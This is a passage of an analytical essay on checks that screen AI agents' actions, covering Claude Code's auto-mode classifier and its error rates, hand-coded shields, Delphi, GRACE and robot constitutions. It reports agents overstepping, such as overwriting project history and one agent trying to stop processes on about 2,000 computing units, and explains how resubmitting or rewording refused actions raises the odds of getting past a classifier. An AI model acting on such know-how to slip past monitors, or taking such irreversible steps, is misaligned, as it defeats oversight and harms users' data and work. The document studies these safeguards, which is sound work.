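2. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for its own action, and the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted instructions.
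3. A quick first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If it flags the command, a second stage reasons through the block rules, the exceptions and what the user authorised. "Free up some space" does not name the archive, and the deletion is irreversible, so the classifier should block it.
5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way, such as listing the largest files and asking which ones to delete. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a human takes over.

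This classifier follows written rules, whereas the moral classifier in the text adventures learned from labelled examples of right and wrong. It is a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's account, and its prompt contains more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and bypassing review. Companies can adapt the rules and, since a later addition, can also forbid certain actions even when a user requests them.

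Estimates of the error rate of Claude Code's auto mode vary widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large comparison with human reviewers, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Test cases | Source | Missed violations (%) | False blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
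| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | – | 0.4 |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | 17 | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Anthropic | 5.7 | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | Anthropic | 11 | – |
| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | besthub.dev | 81.0 | 19.8 |

The 52 real cases are the most like the Miller example, because an agent produced them while trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate of missed violations could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic accepted some of these misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage reduces these false blocks to 0.4 per cent of ordinary calls.

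In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The hard part of recognition was therefore working out what the user had authorised. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

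The ambiguous tasks test this weakness, which helps explain the 81 per cent. The fixed rules also contributed, since the published rates imply that they let through 51 of the 115 missed actions without sending them to the classifier. Of the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 per cent of the violations and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the rest. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because programmers can review and undo them with version control, but version control doesn't help with a file that was never saved in it. The stress test is the only one in the table from outside Anthropic. Its figures come from a second-hand summary, and another Claude model, with human verification, decided which actions were violations.

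### Human reviewers and experience in use

An imperfect action check can still do better than a tired human. To compare auto mode with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks without telling them what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

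The testers' own files were not at risk, and people protecting their own work might read more carefully. The study also used only dangerous commands for this comparison, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. But the decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue, and it weakens the case for AgentSpec's user inspection when a rule triggers often.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This evidence comes from real use but is weaker than an experiment, because users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm. Anthropic also arranged for outside testers to attack the system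 deliberately. In these tests, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements, and none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded.

According to a report from within the company, the agent tried during one long session to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Such reports show that the check can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

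Customers' reports are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a software team says that roughly 10 per cent of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal. The article calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of calls and a session contains 26 calls, the chance of at least one false block is

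$$
1-0.996^{26}\approx 0.10
$$

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans and stopped charging users on those plans for the small amount of extra text the classifier processes. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

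## How hand-coded rules and trained classifiers fail

Most tests of hand-coded checks did not test whether the system could recognize its situation. Arkin's team assumed that the ethical governor would receive correct target labels. Winfield's team told the rescue robot where the hole was, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the inputs of their Seaquest shield from the simulator's internal state. A moral classifier has to both interpret a phrase such as "I take tablets" and judge it, so its error rate includes every mistake about what the phrase describes. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their classifier with correct labels, nearly all the remaining harm in the text adventures disappeared.

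The coded checks would have done worse with real sensors. Suppose the household robot has a perfect rule against giving anyone medicine prescribed for somebody else. The rule applies only if the robot recognises that the box contains medicine and that the medicine is not the patient's. If the robot gets each fact right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the rule blocks 81 per cent of violations. With a third such condition, it would block 73 per cent. A perfect rule could therefore miss more violations than a classifier that judges the whole action and is right 90 per cent of the time.

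Existing experiments show that hand-coded rules and trained classifiers make different kinds of errors, but we can't tell which makes fewer because the experiments gave one of them an easier task.

| | Hand-coded rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an error | A case the author did not foresee, or a false input | A misleading phrase, a missing fact or an unfamiliar case |
| Whether errors repeat | The same error in every case that fits the gap | Scattered, with clusters that are hard to describe |
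| How an error shows itself | Often as odd behaviour, such as freezing, but sometimes not at all | Rarely, because a wrong score looks like a right one |
| What happens when the agent optimises against the check | It cannot get past a sound rule, but can use a gap every time | The more actions it tries, the likelier a harmful one passes |
| What a repair costs | A new line, plus a search for conflicts with other rules | New labels, retraining and fresh tests |
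| Who can inspect it | Anyone who can read the rules and knows what the inputs mean | Nobody by reading, only by testing |

### From trigger to symptom

A hand-coded rule fails on cases its author did not include. For example, an AgentSpec condition that searches for the command `rm` misses a deletion written in Python. A trained classifier can fail even on a clear case because of the way the case is worded, as when Delphi approved genocide "if it creates jobs".

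If a company installs the same faulty rule in 1,000 robots, all of them fail in the same situation. Copies of one classifier would also fail together if they received identical text. But an engineer who finds one failure of a rule can usually describe all the others. For example, a rule that blocks commands containing `rm` misses every deletion that doesn't contain it. With a classifier, the engineer can only guess which other sentences will fail.

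The language models that van Nuenen tested as judges sometimes changed their verdict on identical text, so an agent could get a refused action approved by submitting it again.

Some failures of coded checks are easy to notice. The Bristol robot dithered between two people, and Neufeld's strictest Pac-Man never left its starting point. But coded checks can also miss a violation without any sign. If the governor's sensors overlooked a cemetery, its report would list no prohibition. A shield can stop restricting the agent, without raising an alarm, once the world no longer matches its model. Classifiers normally give no sign of an error. A score of 0.2 for a harmful action looks the same as a score of 0.2 for a harmless one, and the classifiers trained on ETHICS were only somewhat less certain about disputed cases than about clear ones.

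### Rare violations and repeated tries

False alarms are at least visible, but they can outnumber true ones when violations are rare, even if the check seldom errs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a check misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 9 harmful actions, misses 1 and blocks about 10 harmless ones. Almost 99 per cent of its decisions are correct, yet about half its alarms are false. The designers would have to cut the rate of false blocks to 0.1 per cent for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

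The same arithmetic applies to coded rules, but their errors may be easier to fix. If a rule forbids a robot to pour anything, one exception for water would correct every false block. A classifier whose false alarms come from many unrelated phrases cannot be corrected with a comparable edit.

These figures are for an agent that proposes each action once. Repeated attempts raise the risk, as the household robot's 20 shortcuts showed. With the same miss rate of 10 per cent, even ten independent attempts at a harmful goal give a 65 per cent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). To keep that chance to 5 per cent, designers would need a miss rate of about 0.5 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts is easier. Claude Code's auto mode hands over to a human after three refusals in a row, and at the same 10 per cent miss rate, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes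 would be only 27 per cent.

If the classifier approves either all ten actions or none, the chance of at least one success falls from 65 to 10 per cent, but any success means that all ten are approved. An agent that learns from refusals, however, can do better than the calculation predicts, because each refusal gives it a clue about which wording to avoid. The 65 per cent figure is therefore illustrative and could be too high or too low for a real agent.

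A coded rule treats the same action the same way every time. If it blocks deletion with `rm` but misses the Python version, the agent can never delete files the first way and can always delete them the second way. A gap matters only if the agent can take an action that falls within it. If a shield's model and inputs are correct, the agent will find no gap, however long it searches. No classifier offers this assurance, which is the strongest reason to keep coded checks wherever someone can write the norm and measure the facts.

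### Repair and inspection

Neufeld's team repaired its Pac-Man supervisor by reading the violation reports and adding one norm, without retraining the agent. Such repairs take little work to write but can interfere with other rules. The research on dynamic shields showed that two rules that each leave a robot one way out of a room can trap it when combined.

Repairing a classifier starts with more data, such as the corrected answers used to train Delphi+, and nobody can predict which wrong verdicts will remain after retraining. A small edit can also do serious damage to a rule-based check or a classifier, as when changing one line reversed the Bristol assistant's behavior.

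Finding out what a classifier has learned takes an experiment. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) adapted standard psychological questionnaires about ethics into short descriptions and recorded whether Delphi labelled each one good, bad or discretionary. The hypothesis was that Delphi's implicit principles would resemble the views of young English-speaking North Americans, like those who had labelled its training data. By contrast, anyone can read in the governor's rules that it forbids attacks near cemeteries. But readable rules make only part of a check open to inspection. Reading the rule `TargetDiscriminated`, for example, does not reveal how often the camera mistakes a shepherd for a soldier.

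### A learned risk estimate inside a shield

Since each kind of check is strong where the other is weak, researchers have long tried to combine them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes GenEth, a program the Andersons created in 2014. GenEth derives general principles from dilemmas with known solutions, and it passes its test if it performs as an ethical expert would. The learned principle is a readable rule, so people can inspect and correct it. But the dilemmas are already broken down into duties, actions and features, so GenEth doesn't have to recognize these itself.

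Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tests a learned component inside a shield. It implements a delivery robot proposed by Baum and colleagues, which must neither push people off a bridge nor leave them to drown. The robot learns explicit rules from a program that serves as moral judge, which in the tests ranked rescue above not pushing. One neural network handles deliveries and another carries out rescues. A third estimates whether each move would push somebody into the water, and the shield blocks any move with an estimate above 0.8.

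Somebody ended up in the water in 631 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the robot carried out a rescue every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times. All the pushes happened when the two duties conflicted, and the risk network had correctly flagged every move onto an occupied square, so the ranking caused the pushes, not the network. Dargasz could establish this because the rules and the risk estimates are separate. Finding the cause would have been much harder with a single trained policy.

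The ranking was still a poor guide. For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent without explicit rules on a weighted sum of rewards for deliveries and moral conduct. It pushed nobody and rescued someone in all 874 runs in which somebody went into the water. When a person was on the bridge, it waited one step for them to move, which left enough time for the rescue. However, it had also learned where one person always fell in and went there beforehand to wait, which would not help if the person fell in somewhere else.

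A fixed ranking also does not reflect how likely each harm is. In a further test, every run began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision pushed the other person into the water half the time. When a drowning person had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the robot rescued them in time in 761 of 1,000 runs. When Dargasz raised that chance to 30 per cent, the robot succeeded in only 413 runs and pushed somebody into the water in 450. It applied the same ranking in both cases because its rules contain no probabilities.

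Combining the two parts also introduced an error that neither has alone. The moral judge program treated any step onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the risk network had received penalties only for actual pushes, so it let the robot walk up to a person and stop. The program therefore kept correcting the robot for breaking a rule the robot had already learned. Someone reading the rule would not notice this mismatch, because the network's version of "do not push" exists only in its weights.

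Engineers should also expect an agent's behaviour to get worse if they add or remove a shield after training. In a world with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person, a robot trained without the shield kept trying to use the blocked bridge, and once the shield was on, it reached its goal in none of 1,000 runs. A robot trained with the shield reached it in all of them. Könighofer's Snake agents that were trained with a shield became more dangerous when it was off.

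In all these tests, the simulator supplied the labels "person on the bridge" and "person drowning". The learned component predicted the consequences of a move, but the tests, like Arkin's simulations, did not evaluate recognition.

### Explicit principles around a learned model

Delphi-Hybrid adds coded principles to Delphi, a model that at least attempts recognition. It checks the consistency of verdicts on a sentence, its parts and its paraphrases, so it can remove an isolated mistake but not one that appears in all of them. It did worse than Delphi alone on ordinary cases, so some of its corrections were errors.

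The hybrid also required somebody to choose its ten coded principles, which the developers had wanted to avoid. In their original account of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues defended learning from examples partly by arguing that humanity has not agreed on general moral principles and that scientists should not impose their own. At least the choice of principles is visible, unlike the choices that thousands of crowd workers made when labelling the examples.

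Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, place explicit components before and after a learned agent. They object to training one policy to handle both the task and its moral limits, because such a policy tends to fail in unfamiliar situations and gives the people it affects no specific rule to contest. GRACE extends the bridge robot's design. Its Moral Module first derives the permitted kinds of action, such as "protect the patient's data". The agent then proposes a concrete action, such as dialling a number, and a Guard blocks it if it does not belong to a permitted kind.

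Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that must protect private data and follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the second rule ranked higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The message reveals his location, so only the privacy rule applies, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, so the Moral Module adds this duty and ranks it above privacy.

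Next, the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the duty to report against the patient's wishes, so the Moral Module permits both reporting and standing by, and the learned agent chooses between them. Jahn and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent can estimate the danger and whether help would arrive in time. But it leaves the most serious decision in the example to the opaque component that the rules were supposed to constrain. A more cautious design would refer an unranked conflict to the adviser before the assistant acted.

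GRACE makes errors easier to locate. When the adviser objects to an action, the Moral Module compares the objection with the list of permitted actions it had issued. If the list was wrong, the rules need correcting. Otherwise, the agent took an action outside the list and the Guard failed to stop it. Recognition errors can still occur, because a program must still infer from the patient's words whether harm is foreseeable. A patient who only says that he won't need his next appointment might trigger no rule at all. Each gap remains until somebody notices the result and reports it.

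Two proof-of-concept implementations exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but Jahn and colleagues have yet to evaluate the full architecture. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the agent complies, and how well the system learns from real human overseers. The therapy example shows how the parts would interact but gives no error rates.

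### Written constitutions for robots

A language model can also apply rules written in ordinary words to a robot's instructions, much as Claude Code's auto mode does for commands. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a list of such rules a constitution and place it in the model's prompt. They also have models write the rules. One model is given a photograph of a home or an office and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the scene and a rule against the bad ones.

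In a further step, called auto-amending, the model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which has 1,140 human labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each instruction violated the constitution. In a second, adversarial test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution it had.

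| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal (%) | Agreement with people, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6 | 63.4 |
| 128 generated rules, amended once | 25,856 | 80.6 | 64.4 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

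The last constitution has the highest average over the two tests, 84.3 per cent, which Sermanet and colleagues highlight. In normal use, the model scores only about 4 points higher with it than with no constitution. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, since a model without a constitution has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. Picking the best of 339 candidates on the same cases also inflates the winner's score.

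The gain in the adversarial test is much larger. A long, specific text can evidently replace much of the model's own judgement. But the attack was mild, because the hostile prompt included an instruction to obey the constitution, which a real attacker would leave out.

The table also shows that amending a rule written in ordinary language can have side effects. After one round of amendments, the 128 rules scored 5 points lower in normal use, and after ten rounds, Asimov's laws did worse in both tests. Each amendment corrected an imagined case, but the new wording could also change how the model applied the rule elsewhere, which makes amending a constitution more like retraining a classifier than editing a line of code.

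Longer constitutions are harder to inspect. Sermanet and colleagues want humans to review every constitution before use, but the best one is about 50,000 words long. A version of about 17,000 characters scored almost as well, with 83.9 per cent in normal use and 79.6 per cent in the adversarial test.

That shorter constitution came from science fiction. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a language model recalled decisions by machines in 824 works and wrote rules that would have prevented the bad ones. On new questions from the same source, a constitution built from such rules raised a model's agreement with people from 79.4 to 95.8 per cent. The test contained 264 answers to 51 questions, so disagreements fell from about 54 to 11. The test is easier than everyday life would be, because it used only answers on which the human voters agreed, and a language model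 had written the questions and answers as well as the rules.

Sermanet and colleagues also connected their system to live video. It correctly refused to let a user cut a hand with a knife, citing its rule against harming living things. It then refused to let someone cut a banana, citing a rule that protected fragile objects. Because the refusal named the rule, a reader could see which rule needed an exception, but could not have told from its wording that the system would treat a banana as fragile. The system also refused to let someone cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because people disagree about using animals for food.

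In a last experiment, a second model screened seven harmful driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign, that attackers had already got a robot's main model to produce. It caught five with no constitution or special instructions, and all seven with the best constitutions. A perfect score on seven commands is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 35 per cent. The set contained no harmless commands, so the experiment could not show whether the model would wrongly block them.

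The driving commands came with images of the road. Sermanet and colleagues excluded robots that receive only text, because an attacker can tell such a robot that the bomb on its back is a cake, and no constitution would stop the robot from delivering it. They propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command against trusted camera images, but they have not built it.
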